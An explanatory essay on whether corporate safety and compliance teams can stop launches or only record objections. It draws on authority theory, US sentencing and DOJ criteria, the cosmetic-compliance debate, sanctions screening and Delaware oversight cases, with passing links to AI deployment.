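# Whether corporate safety and compliance teams can enforce their mandates, and what that means for AI deployment

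## What safety and compliance teams do, and what authority means

Large companies employ staff, including lawyers, compliance officers, risk managers, internal auditors and product safety engineers, to keep the company within the law and its own rules and to prevent serious harm to customers or the public. This work puts them at odds with colleagues who have sales targets or launch dates to meet. People who study companies disagree about whether these staff can stop a profitable decision or can only record their objections. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build AI models and the organisations that use them rely on these staff to refuse unsafe or unlawful systems.

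American companies built much of this apparatus within the last fifty years. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) traces it to the corruption scandals of the 1970s and 1980s, many of which involved defence firms that had defrauded the US government. The contractors agreed on internal policies to prevent and report misconduct, partly because they preferred policing themselves to having outsiders do it. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, gave other companies a financial reason to do the same. A convicted firm with an "effective compliance program" could cut its fine by as much as 95%. In an example Soltes cites, a firm with more than 5,000 employees whose staff cause a $10 million loss would be fined $20–40 million without such a programme and $4–8 million with one.

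### Who does what

A hypothetical case shows how the jobs differ. A company makes electric heaters, and the division head wants a new portable model in shops by 1 November, before the cold weather. A product safety engineer tests 200 units and finds that the thermostat sticks in three of them. She belongs to the safety function, the staff who assess whether a product or operation could cause harm. A company lawyer works out what the law requires of a manufacturer that knows about such a fault. A compliance officer checks that the division meets those requirements and follows the company's own launch rules. A risk manager estimates what a fire or a recall would cost. Months later, an internal auditor may review the files from a sample of launches, including this one, to check whether everyone followed the rules.

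These roles are less distinct in real companies. Peregrine (2021), in *What Boards Should Do to Assure Ethics, Compliance Chiefs Have More Power*, notes that compliance and ethics chiefs often have to judge whether someone has broken a statute, which is also the chief legal officer's job. Peregrine, a lawyer who advises boards, would give the chief legal officer the final say on what the law means, and thinks most boards can already give all these officers more authority, money and access.

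The three lines model is the usual way to describe these jobs. The first line is the managers who run the business and own its risks, so the heater division owns the risk of a fire. The second line is the specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The IIA in Britain counts compliance, risk management, quality and IT departments among them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

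The Three Lines Model belongs to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. A revised version, written mainly for boards, has been part of the IIA's *Statements of Position* since 8 July 2026. It calls for safeguards when a chief auditor also takes on second-line work, since that auditor could end up checking their own department. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged, with the second line working "in support of management" and audit making no management decisions.

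The map shows who owns a risk and who monitors it, but not who decides when they disagree. Unless another company rule prevents it, the head of the heater division can listen to the engineer and ship the heater anyway.

### Formal and real authority

Even a company rule that gave the engineer the last word might change little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They attributed the gap to differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

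Their model has a superior, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and recommends one. Each puts effort into finding out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. Her favourite project is worth $B$ to her. If his favourite goes ahead instead, she gets $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well his choice suits her. When she is informed, she picks her own project. When she is not and he is, she does best to approve whatever he suggests. Before the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

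$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

The first term covers the cases where her formal authority is also real, and the second covers those where he decides and she signs. Suppose she is busy and $E$ is 0.2, while he is diligent and $e$ is 0.9. Although the organisation chart always shows her in charge, she makes the choice 20% of the time and he makes it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the other 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

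Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift control to subordinates: the superior has too many matters to supervise, the decision is urgent, or several superiors must all agree before any of them can intervene. They remark that company directors who get involved only once the annual report is finished usually have to approve it. A safety lead who first sees the heater file on 30 October is in much the same position.

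The theory implies that safety and compliance staff can have more or less influence than their formal authority suggests. A reviewer who must sign off on every launch is the superior in the model. But if she handles forty launches a month and has no test data of her own, she will usually defer to the division's judgement. The engineer has no formal authority, yet she may in effect decide if the chief executive knows nothing about thermostats and trusts her to want what the company wants. If he thinks safety staff object to everything, her knowledge gives her much less influence.

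The rubber-stamping result assumes that an uninformed superior would rather approve something than nothing, which fits compliance work badly. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the possible projects would seriously harm the superior. An uninformed superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that rules that project out. This is much like a compliance officer's rule of "no test results, no signature", and it is the best reason to think that a required signature is worth having even when the reviewer starts out ignorant.

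However, a subordinate may withhold information from a superior who has the formal power to overrule him. In the model, he volunteers information only if he expects to gain more from the superior's informed choice than from getting his own way, which becomes less likely as their interests diverge. Giving a safety team more power over the heater division could therefore lead the division to tell it less.

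### A ladder of powers

Formal authority comes in degrees, and companies use words like "approval" and "review" so loosely that it is unclear which degree they mean. If the engineer's boss, the safety lead, objects to the heater, what happens next depends on how much power she has.

| Power of the safety lead | What it means | Who can still ship the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | She may give an opinion; nobody has to ask for it | The division head, without reading the test report |
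| Mandatory consultation | The division must get her opinion before launch | The division head, after hearing her out |
| Required sign-off | The launch needs her signature; a manager senior to both settles disputes | That manager, such as a head of products |
| Veto that the chief executive can override | Her refusal stands unless the chief executive reverses it | The chief executive |
| Veto that only the board can override | Her refusal binds the chief executive too | The board of directors |
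| Veto protected by law | The law requires her approval, and no one in the company may override it | Nobody, lawfully, while she refuses |

The biggest step on this ladder is from consultation to sign-off. On the two lowest rungs, the heater ships unless somebody senior intervenes, so the safety lead has to find an ally and persuade them before 1 November. Consultation adds a delay and a document, but it doesn't change who decides. The document may matter a great deal after a fire, when lawyers ask who knew about the three thermostats. From sign-off upwards, the heater stays in the warehouse unless the division head finds somebody willing to overrule the safety lead.

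Each rung above that raises the rank of the person who must take responsibility for the override, but there are still ways to get around the safety lead. A chief executive who cannot override her may still be able to replace her, or to relabel the first 5,000 heaters a "customer trial" that falls outside the launch rules. A veto against the chief executive is therefore only as strong as the rules on who can dismiss its holder and who decides what counts as a launch. Legal protection, on the top rung, is one way to address this.

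The strength of a veto also depends on when it can be used. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior can stop the project later, at a cost. The superior will stop it only if the damage would exceed that cost. A right to recall the heater after 50,000 have sold is therefore much weaker than a right to hold it back, even if the company calls both a veto.

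### What US judges and prosecutors look for

The American authorities do not require compliance staff to have any particular level of authority. The U.S. Sentencing Commission explains that only two things lower a convicted organisation's culpability under the sentencing guidelines: an effective compliance programme, and self-reporting, cooperation or acceptance of responsibility. Section 8B2.1, which defines such a programme, requires the people who run it from day to day to have "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access" to the board or a board committee. As written, a company could meet that standard with a well-funded officer whom managers must consult but may then ignore.

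Federal prosecutors ask more pointed questions. They take them from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which helps them decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. They start from three: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. Under the heading "Autonomy and Resources" they then ask:

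- whether compliance concerns have ever led the company to stop, modify or look harder at a deal
- how compliance staff compare with other departments in rank, pay and access to decision-makers, and how quickly they leave
- whether the company has refused their requests for resources, and on what grounds
- whether they can get the data they need in reasonable time, and whether the company spends far more on technology for finding business than on technology for finding risks
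- how often they meet directors, and whether senior managers sit in on those meetings

Prosecutors also ask whether the company has an anti-retaliation policy and whether managers have hindered compliance staff. The question about stopped deals is the most useful of these, because a company cannot answer it by producing a policy.

The department sets no pass mark for the questions, which it describes as neither a checklist nor a formula. Soltes complained that the first version, from 2017, gave no indication of what a satisfactory answer would be, though many firms treated it as a definition of effectiveness.

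These general criteria have changed little since September 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement* page lists the 2024 questions next to a department-wide enforcement policy dated 10 March 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, that policy still expects effective, risk-based programmes. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* describes a later memo that requires prosecutors in a new division to follow the wider department's policies too. Appel's *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (2026) reports that Tysen Duva, the head of the Criminal Division, told a conference in late October that boards and executives must approve ample resources for compliance.

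The substantial addition is guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". The department announced it on 3 December 2026 in *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular compliance structure, so it gives nobody a veto. Prosecutors will not accept technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" as sufficient proof that a programme works. They may give credit to a programme with proper attention and resources even if it failed to prevent misconduct.

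Prosecutors will also look at whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around its AI, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. A company that overrides its safety staff and keeps no record of their warnings will struggle to give such an account.

### Five tests

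The theory and the official questions suggest five checks for any team with a mandate to say no. A team can pass one check and fail another, so each needs its own evidence.

1. A written power. Some document should give the team its right to refuse, and it should be clear which rung of the ladder that right sits on and who can override it.
2. A record of its use. The best evidence is a launch that the team stopped, delayed or changed, along with any override and the name of the person who ordered it. An empty record is hard to read: the team may be toothless, or managers may have stopped proposing what they expect it to refuse.
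3. Resources. The team needs enough skilled people, money and time to examine a decision before the deadline. Without them its signature mostly endorses somebody else's judgement.
4. Protection from retaliation. What counts is who can dismiss the team's members, cut their pay or rewrite their jobs, and what became of the last person who objected.
5. Access to information. A team that sees the raw test results is far better placed than one that sees only the division's summary, and it also needs a way to reach the board without going through the executives it is objecting to. American bank supervisors build a similar idea into the term "effective challenge", which means criticism by informed and independent staff that leads to changes.

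## The view that compliance mostly protects the company's appearance

Some of these tests are easy to pass. It takes a lawyer an afternoon to draft a written power to refuse, and a company can hire a compliance officer without ever letting that person stop a sale. Sceptics think many programmes are little more than "cosmetic compliance", meaning that they look effective to outsiders but do little to change conduct. The heater company's version would have a launch rule, a sign-off form and a safety lead with an impressive title, but the results from the 200 test units would never arrive before launch.

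Krawiec (2003), a law professor, makes the legal argument for this view in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. American law is more lenient towards companies with "effective" compliance programmes, but judges and regulators struggle to tell these from imitations, particularly after a violation, when even a good programme has visibly failed. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt an imitation, keep the profit and still receive leniency. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want their staff to obey the law. But their companies also spend money on the same codes, hotlines and training, because they need them to avoid harsh treatment when somebody eventually breaks a rule.

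Under the guidelines Krawiec describes, an effective programme could by itself cut a fine by up to 60%, and by up to 95% when combined with other credits. Yet courts gave the programme credit to only two organisations between 1994 and 2001. Krawiec's explanation is that most convicted organisations were small firms, which often could not afford a programme and were ineligible anyway because senior managers had taken part in the crime. Large companies could usually negotiate a settlement or plea, and their programmes counted in the negotiations. Prosecutors therefore often have to spot sham programmes, and in 2003 they did not yet have the Justice Department's question about stopped deals.

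Employment law offers clearer examples because judges have had to explain in writing how they assessed a company's programme. In 2000 a federal appeals court considered a harassment claim against the supermarket chain Publix by an employee who had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company did not know about the harassment because the employee had not used the complaint channels named in its well-publicised policy. Without that policy, the complaints to the three managers might well have been enough to establish that the company knew.

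The policy in that case shifted a risk from the company to the employee. A compliance programme can also shift blame onto the wrongdoer alone, because a company with a long code of conduct can present itself as the victim of a rogue employee. This defence does not always work. After the British bank Barings collapsed, the group claimed not to have known about the account its Singapore trader had used, although it had sent S$1.7 billion to cover trades in it. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister concluded that, if the group really had not known, key managers had probably been grossly negligent or wilfully blind.

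Krawiec also looks at who decided what "effective" means. Early drafts of the sentencing guidelines gave no credit for compliance programmes. Business groups lobbied hard for such credit, defence contractors testified about their own scheme, and the final text closely resembled that scheme. Lawyers and consultants then told companies what the vague standard required, and sold it to them. Some in the trade called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". This history explains how a bad standard could survive, but it doesn't prove that the standard is bad, since the defence contractors may have known something about preventing fraud.

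### The arithmetic of a cheap programme

A hypothetical company shows how strong the incentive can be. Its staff have a 50% chance of committing a violation, and if they do, the authorities have a 10% chance of detecting it. The full fine is $F$, in millions of dollars. A cosmetic compliance programme costs $1 million and prevents no violations, while a real one costs $8 million and cuts the chance of a violation to 20%. A programme that earns credit reduces the fine by 60%.

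With no programme, the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.1 × $F$, or 0.05$F$. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way. For example, with a real programme that earns credit, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 × $F$, or 0.008$F$.

| Choice | Cost of programme | Expected fine if any programme earns credit | Expected fine if only the real one does | Expected fine if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
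| No programme | 0 | 0.05$F$ | 0.05$F$ | 0.05$F$ |
| Cosmetic | 1 | 0.02$F$ | 0.05$F$ | 0.05$F$ |
| Real | 8 | 0.008$F$ | 0.008$F$ | 0.02$F$ |

If regulators cannot tell the two programmes apart, the real one is cheaper only when

$$8 + 0.008F < 1 + 0.02F$$

This simplifies to 7 < 0.012$F$, so the fine must exceed about $583 million. If the fine is between about $33 million and $583 million, the cosmetic programme is cheapest.

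If regulators can tell a real programme from a cosmetic one and credit only the real one, the cosmetic programme wastes $1 million. The real programme then costs less than having none when 8 + 0.008$F$ < 0.05$F$, which means when $F$ is above about $190 million.

At a fine of $300 million, a company with undiscerning regulators expects to pay a total of $7 million with the cosmetic programme and $10.4 million with the real one. Nobody there has to want the violation, because a finance director who knows nothing about it and compares two quotes will pick the cosmetic programme.

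The example leaves out the profit from the violation, and including it weakens the financial case for the real programme. If each violation earns the company $20 million, the real programme gives up 30% of that on average, or $6 million, and the fine must exceed about $1,083 million before the real programme is cheaper. Lost business strengthens the case. If getting caught also costs $100 million in lost business, and profit is again left out, the real programme saves an extra $3 million on average and the threshold drops to about $333 million. Above roughly $233 million in lost business, the real programme is cheaper even with no fine.

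It also holds the chance of detection fixed, which favours the real programme. Hotlines and audits produce records that can reach the authorities through a whistleblower or a subpoena. If the real programme raised the chance of detection from 10% to 25%, its expected fine would be 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × $F$, or 0.02$F$, the same as the cosmetic one's. No fine, however large, would then make the real programme worth the extra $7 million.

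### How the appearance becomes the standard

Sociologists describe how a compliance office can end up mostly protecting the company's appearance without anyone choosing that result, even when everyone involved acts in good faith. An organisation sets up an office or a procedure because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have one. Managers do not inspect it closely, because doing so would reveal how little it has to do with the daily work, and outsiders are reassured by its existence. Sociologists call this lasting gap between stated policy and daily practice "decoupling".

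*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) applies this idea to equal employment law. It argues that companies set up anti-discrimination offices but give their staff no real authority to change how managers behave. Because the law is vague, these offices and procedures come to define compliance for the companies that adopt them, then for the lawyers who advise those companies, and eventually for judges. Many federal judges represented or helped run large organisations before becoming judges.

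Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a representative sample of federal discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They looked for deference, where a judge treated a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it was adequate. Deference grew over the period and was more common where judges had to infer an employer's intent than in hostile-environment cases, even though the Supreme Court had made company procedures legally relevant there. Judges seem to have relied on the procedures most when what they had to decide was hardest to observe.

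Krieger and colleagues used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees, so it is hard to attribute to a general sympathy for business. The researchers suggest that judges associate familiar procedures with fairness and, being busy, do not correct that impression. But a judge who has already decided that a claim is weak may cite the company's policy as one more reason to reject it, in which case the association would overstate how often the policies changed the outcome. Even so, the opinions show judges accepting programmes they had not examined, which supports the cosmetic view.

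### Why honest managers avoid testing

A company that tests its compliance programme properly may find that it doesn't work, and will then have a written record of the failure. In *Testing Compliance*, Garrett and Mitchell (2020) argue that managers who sincerely hope their programme works may still prefer not to find out, because prosecutors, plaintiffs' lawyers and journalists could use the results against them. They call this rational ignorance.

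Compliance staff also have reasons not to test whether their training works. If a test showed that it had failed, the officer who designed it would have to report this, perhaps with no money to replace it. It is safer for the officer to teach employees their general duties and adjust the course after each complaint. Regulators who imposed a programme in a settlement may not want to learn that it wasted money either. Garrett and Mitchell call the result a "compliance trap", in which companies keep spending more on programmes that nobody validates.

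Their main example is Siemens, the German engineering group, which pleaded guilty in 2008 after paying more than $1.4 billion in bribes. It agreed to $1.6 billion in fines and four years under outside monitors, and by most accounts at the time its compliance programme became much better. In 2014 journalists asked for the monitors' reports. The Justice Department opposed the request, arguing partly that disclosure would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme, and the judge largely agreed. Garrett and Mitchell find it odd that the department would not want other companies to learn how to prevent bribery.

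They also checked what the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, publish about compliance. Almost all describe extensive programmes, but few disclose any systematic attempt to measure their effects. This is weaker evidence that companies don't measure them than it looks, since a company afraid of its results would also keep them private. Garrett and Mitchell would require companies to report on their efforts to validate their programmes, and would bar opponents from using those reports or the underlying data in court.

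### Liability without credit, and Aviram's reply

Krawiec (2005), in *Organizational Misconduct*, proposes that the law stop rewarding companies for having compliance programmes. A company would be liable whenever its staff broke the law on its behalf, whatever precautions it had taken. It would then have a reason to spend on prevention as long as the spending saved more than it cost, and no judge would have to assess its programme.

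In the invented example, this rule makes the real programme worth buying when 8 + 0.02$F$ < 0.05$F$, or when the fine is above about $267 million. The standard economic recipe sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, so a $267 million fine suits a violation that does $26.7 million of harm. Cutting the chance of such a violation by 30 percentage points prevents $8 million of harm on average, exactly what the programme costs. If perfectly discerning regulators gave credit, the company would buy the programme at a $190 million fine, when it prevents only about $5.7 million of harm.

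But credit can match Krawiec's rule even when regulators make mistakes. If they always recognise the real programme but the cosmetic one fools them about 52% of the time, the company again switches to the real programme at a fine of about $267 million. If they are fooled less often, companies switch at a lower fine under credit than under strict liability. The choice between the two systems therefore depends heavily on how often cosmetic programmes pass. Krawiec's court cases show that some do, but not how often.

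A well-known objection to strict liability is that it discourages companies from looking for misconduct, since whatever they find becomes evidence against them. Krawiec replies that the law can keep internal findings out of court and reduce penalties for companies that cooperate and report the violations their programmes uncover. In a survey she cites in a footnote, more than three-quarters of companies said they carried out environmental audits whether or not the law protected the results, but most did not report the violations they found, even in states that offered protection.

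Parts of the legal system have worked much as Krawiec proposed. Stucke's *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* reports that in 2014 neither American antitrust prosecutors nor the European Union reduced a company's penalties for price-fixing because it had a compliance programme. The American prosecutors held that a programme's benefit lay in preventing the crime. Some other countries, including Britain, France and Canada, might reduce a company's antitrust fine for having a programme.

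Aviram's *In Defense of Imperfect Compliance Programs* (2005) accepts for the sake of argument that courts cannot judge how good a compliance programme is, but suggests that they can recognise an entirely empty one. A company that wants credit for its programme must therefore prevent at least some misconduct, probably including the most conspicuous kind. If the most conspicuous misconduct is also the most profitable, the rest may no longer be worth the risk.

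Aviram adds that fines are only part of the punishment. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, lost many clients before any court had punished it. In Aviram's invented example, a company gains $5 from misconduct. An effective programme costs $3 and a sham costs $1, and either would halve a $10 fine. Customers and employees who leave cost the company $6 if it has no programme and $3 if it has a sham, which only some of them see through. The company loses $11 with no programme, $4 with the sham and $3 with the effective one. Without those departures, the company would lose only $1 with the sham, which would be its best choice. A minority of discerning customers can therefore change the decision if they take enough business with them.

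This is the strongest part of Aviram's reply, but customers usually know less about a company's internal controls than a prosecutor with a subpoena does. Aviram concedes that a company can also escape public punishment by merely seeming to prevent misconduct. His reply is most convincing where outsiders eventually see the results themselves, as they would with heaters that catch fire.

Aviram's other defence is what he calls the placebo effect. If 5% of companies commit fraud but investors believe that 50% do, investors will turn down good investments, and a reassuring programme can help even if it prevents no fraud. He admits that reassurance can go too far. Suppose investors correctly put a risk at 10%, and new protections reduce it to 9% while persuading everyone that it is 5%. People will then take risks they would have refused had they known the true figure. A sceptic could fully accept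 that appearances have social value, but reassuring investors does not help an engineer who wants to stop a launch.

### Telling a sham from a weak programme

Much of the evidence for the cosmetic view is equally consistent with a company that is sincere but has a poor programme. A sincere company with a cautious lawyer will copy the official list of features, buy the same training as its competitors and put an overworked officer in charge. As Garrett and Mitchell show, it may also avoid testing whether the programme works. Krawiec cites a study that found more wilful and repeated safety violations at companies with more of the recommended features. The violations may have led to the features, however, because companies that have been in trouble have more reason to adopt them, and settlements often require them.

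A compliance programme run for show should have gaps in different places from one that is merely incompetent. Krawiec separates misconduct that benefits the company, such as price-fixing, from misconduct at its expense, such as embezzlement. A company that runs compliance for show still wants to catch embezzlers, so it should have tight controls on expense claims and loose ones on whatever brings in revenue. An incompetent programme should be bad at catching both kinds of misconduct, though some offences are harder to detect than others.

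If this view is right, compliance spending should also follow legal rewards more closely than risk, and companies should neglect areas of law where compliance programmes earn no credit. Bridgestone, the tyre maker, fits this prediction poorly. Stucke reports that it fixed prices for more than eight years and also bribed foreign officials, and that its controls were clearly deficient in both areas, although American prosecutors gave credit for anti-bribery programmes and none for antitrust ones. Bridgestone is only one company, however, and companies that sincerely want to comply also respond to incentives, so spending that followed legal rewards would not by itself confirm the view.

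The most useful evidence is how managers respond to bad news they did not ask for. A manager might avoid a test in good faith, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation when a manager has the engineer's report on the three thermostats and still ships the heater unchanged or moves the engineer to another job. Companies rarely publish records of such decisions. Those that become public often do so through lawsuits and official inquiries after something has gone wrong, so they over-represent cases where managers ignored the warning.

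## The view that these teams do restrain the business

People who think compliance and safety staff do restrain companies believe these staff look weaker than they are because the public record is biased towards ignored warnings. They point to refusals so routine that nobody reports them, and to bad ideas that managers never propose. They add that ignoring a warning is legally risky, and that good advice changes a product long before anyone needs to block it.

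### A payment that nobody in the bank can release

Banks regularly refuse payments that even their chief executives have no power to approve. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers American sanctions, which forbid dealings with certain people, companies and countries. Suppose a Spanish importer sends $80,000 to a supplier in Dubai through a bank in New York, and the supplier's name resembles one on OFAC's list. Two documents describe what should happen next: FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, from the manual that American bank examiners use, and the *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), written by the Wolfsberg Group of thirteen large international banks.

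1. Before the bank commits to moving the money, its software compares the names, addresses and bank codes in the payment message with the sanctions lists. It looks for near matches as well as exact ones.
2. A near match raises an alert. A trained reviewer compares details such as addresses and dates of birth, decides whether the match is true or false, and records the reasons. Some banks require a second person to agree.
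3. If the match is false, the bank sends the payment on.
4. If it is true, the bank blocks the money by moving it into a separate account that earns interest, and the importer can no longer cancel the payment. Sometimes sanctions forbid a deal although no listed party has an interest in the money. The bank then rejects the payment, which means that it doesn't process it.
5. The bank reports the blocked or rejected payment to OFAC within ten business days.

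Once the bank has correctly blocked the money, none of its staff may release it. It stays in the account until the supplier comes off the list, the government ends the sanctions programme or the customer obtains a licence from OFAC. A bank can ask OFAC for a "compliance release" only if it blocked the money because of an error such as mistaken identity or a typing mistake. ABA Banking Journal's *OFAC revises blocked fund reporting rule* (2024) dates this procedure to a rule of May 2024.

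This is the strongest power a team can have, a veto protected by law. The bank still has some discretion earlier in the process. A manager who wants the payment to go through needs the reviewer to call the match false, so pressure is most likely at that step. FFIEC tells examiners to look at how a bank escalates possible matches. The bank also decides how closely names must match, and it may keep a "Good Guys" list of customers whose names keep causing false alarms.

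The Wolfsberg Group accepts that screening can never detect every risk. Mondaq's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet On Sanctions Due Diligence* describes a British case in which a bank discovered its sanctions breaches through a separate check for politically prominent people, which picked up a variant spelling. The bank had no clear procedure for escalating possible sanctions matches.

Sanctions are also unusually easy to enforce this way, because the reviewer mostly has to decide whether a name is on a list. Some sanctions forbid only certain kinds of business with a company, and the Wolfsberg Group warns that screening payments for names may not detect that business. The engineer with three sticking thermostats has no list and has to persuade people that the risk is too high.

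### Proposals that managers never submit

Most restraint may happen before anyone asks for approval. Suppose the heater company's managers have 100 product ideas a year and the safety lead would refuse 12 of them. In her first year they submit all 100 and she refuses 12. Once they know her standards, they drop 11 of the 12 she would refuse each year and submit the other 89, and she refuses one. Her record now looks much like that of a powerless safety lead who makes one token objection a year, although her standards have kept another 11 dangerous products off the market.

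Refusal doesn't have to be certain to deter managers. If a proposal costs $50,000 to prepare and an approved product earns $400,000, a manager who thinks only about money will submit it when the chance of approval is above 12.5%. Suppose the safety lead refuses 95% of such products. If her refusals always stand, the chance of approval is 5% and the manager drops the idea. If the chief executive overturns one refusal in five, the chance rises to 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) and the manager submits it. A few overrides can therefore undo much of the unseen restraint that comes from managers dropping proposals before review.

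Researchers have difficulty studying companies that avoided trouble. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, a guide to research on business ethics, explains that outsiders may not know about a company's wrongdoing, and that several companies won public praise for their ethics while they were seriously breaking the rules. The argument that these teams restrain the business in ways outsiders can't see therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what managers would do. By the same reasoning, the teams would not restrain managers who expect to win on appeal.

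### Why a warning is risky to ignore

Staff who cannot refuse a launch may still be able to make it legally risky for their superiors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf can argue that the board had no system for learning about serious risks, or that the directors ignored red flags the system raised. Either way, they must show that the directors acted in bad faith rather than made an honest mistake.

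The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. Three people died in a listeria outbreak in 2015. According to the complaint, Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, and managers knew the problem was growing. The complaint also alleged that the board had no food safety committee, didn't require managers to report on food safety, and first discussed listeria two days after a recall began. The court let the claim proceed because these allegations supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to set up a reporting system.

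In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, that officers, the senior executives who run a company from day to day, owe this duty too. The defendant was the head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. The judge thought that most officers are responsible only for their own area but that a chief compliance officer's duty probably covers the whole company. Officers must try in good faith to gather information and must deal with red flags or report them upwards. A compliance officer who consciously ignores red flags can be personally liable to the company, separately from any action by a regulator.

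The ruling drew on an earlier case in which officers of an airline, Tower Air, allegedly did nothing after the company's director of safety told them about maintenance problems. A federal appeals court allowed the claim against them. The safety director's warning made their inaction look like bad faith. Similarly, the heater company's directors can plead ignorance until the engineer writes to them about the thermostats. A compliance officer also has a personal reason to send such a letter, since it is good evidence that the officer took the duty seriously.

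Directors can be held liable under Caremark for failing in their oversight duties, but the risk is remote. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats a description of Caremark as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. In a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman suggests that a case against Meta's directors in July 2025 may have been the first such claim involving a public company director to reach trial.

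The McDonald's suit failed within five weeks, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains. The board controls the company's legal claims, so shareholders who want to sue an officer must first show that the directors cannot fairly decide whether to sue. The shareholders could not show this once the judge had dismissed the claims against the directors, so the judge also dismissed the claim against the head of human resources.

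Bankruptcy removes that obstacle, because a trustee or administrator takes over the claims. The Tower Air case began that way, as did the case against former leaders of the drug company Teligent that Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes. In September 2025 the court let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, but not against the finance chief, whose job did not cover drug regulation. It also held that a board cannot leave managers to choose whether and when to report on compliance. Shareholders of a solvent company sometimes defeat a motion to dismiss too. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports that claims against certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings survived.

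Even when the threat of a lawsuit works, it mainly obliges directors to respond. In the McDonald's case, the judge wanted a good-faith effort and did not ask whether it had fixed the problem. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, describe a similar result after a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in January 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports the board had received. The judge took the reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job, and noted that they had agreed to slow production for quality and safety.

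The Boeing judge also distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh, from clear legal obligations, which they must obey. A compliance officer who can name the law that a launch would break therefore has much more leverage than an engineer who can only describe a danger. The board must consider the engineer's warning seriously, but it may still decide to sell the product.

### Influence instead of refusal

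Some defenders of these teams think that early involvement is a better sign of influence than a veto. Suppose the heater engineer joins the design meetings in March and asks for a better thermostat that costs $1 more. That adds $50,000 for 50,000 heaters, and the division head may agree without being ordered to. If she first sees the design in October, replacing the thermostat in 50,000 finished heaters might cost $12 each, or $600,000, and the company would miss the start of the cold weather. She would then need a veto to get the change made, and even that might not be enough.

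Managers may also respond to a reviewer who blocks often by consulting her late, looking for ways around the launch rules and, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, telling her less. Ethical Systems suggests that executives ask whether compliance officers join business decisions early or have a "largely ministerial role", but it does not compare the two arrangements. Some staff, including many who work on AI ethics inside companies, have only influence.

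Surveys give little evidence of how many compliance officers can stop a deal alone. *Chief risk and compliance officers increasingly vetting business activities*, an undated *Risk.net* article from some time after the financial crisis of 2007–08 began, covers a survey of 180 financial professionals by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the consultancy Navigant. The survey found an 11% gain in respondents who said the chief compliance officer had unilateral authority to curtail specific transactions, a 9% gain for chief risk officers and a 4% fall for chief executives. The article gives only these changes, so the power could have been common or rare both before and after.

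Newer figures on that question are hard to find, and recent surveys measure something vaguer. In Compliance Week's *Survey* for 2024, 74% of compliance professionals said they had a regular seat at the leadership table. The survey had 227 respondents that November and December, about a third of them chief compliance or ethics officers. In Compliance Week's *Inside the Mind*, two-thirds of respondents said that compliance influenced business strategy. In both cases, respondents were telling a trade publication about their own importance, and having a regular seat at the leadership table doesn't show that they ever changed a launch.

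### Looking for restraint that leaves no refusals

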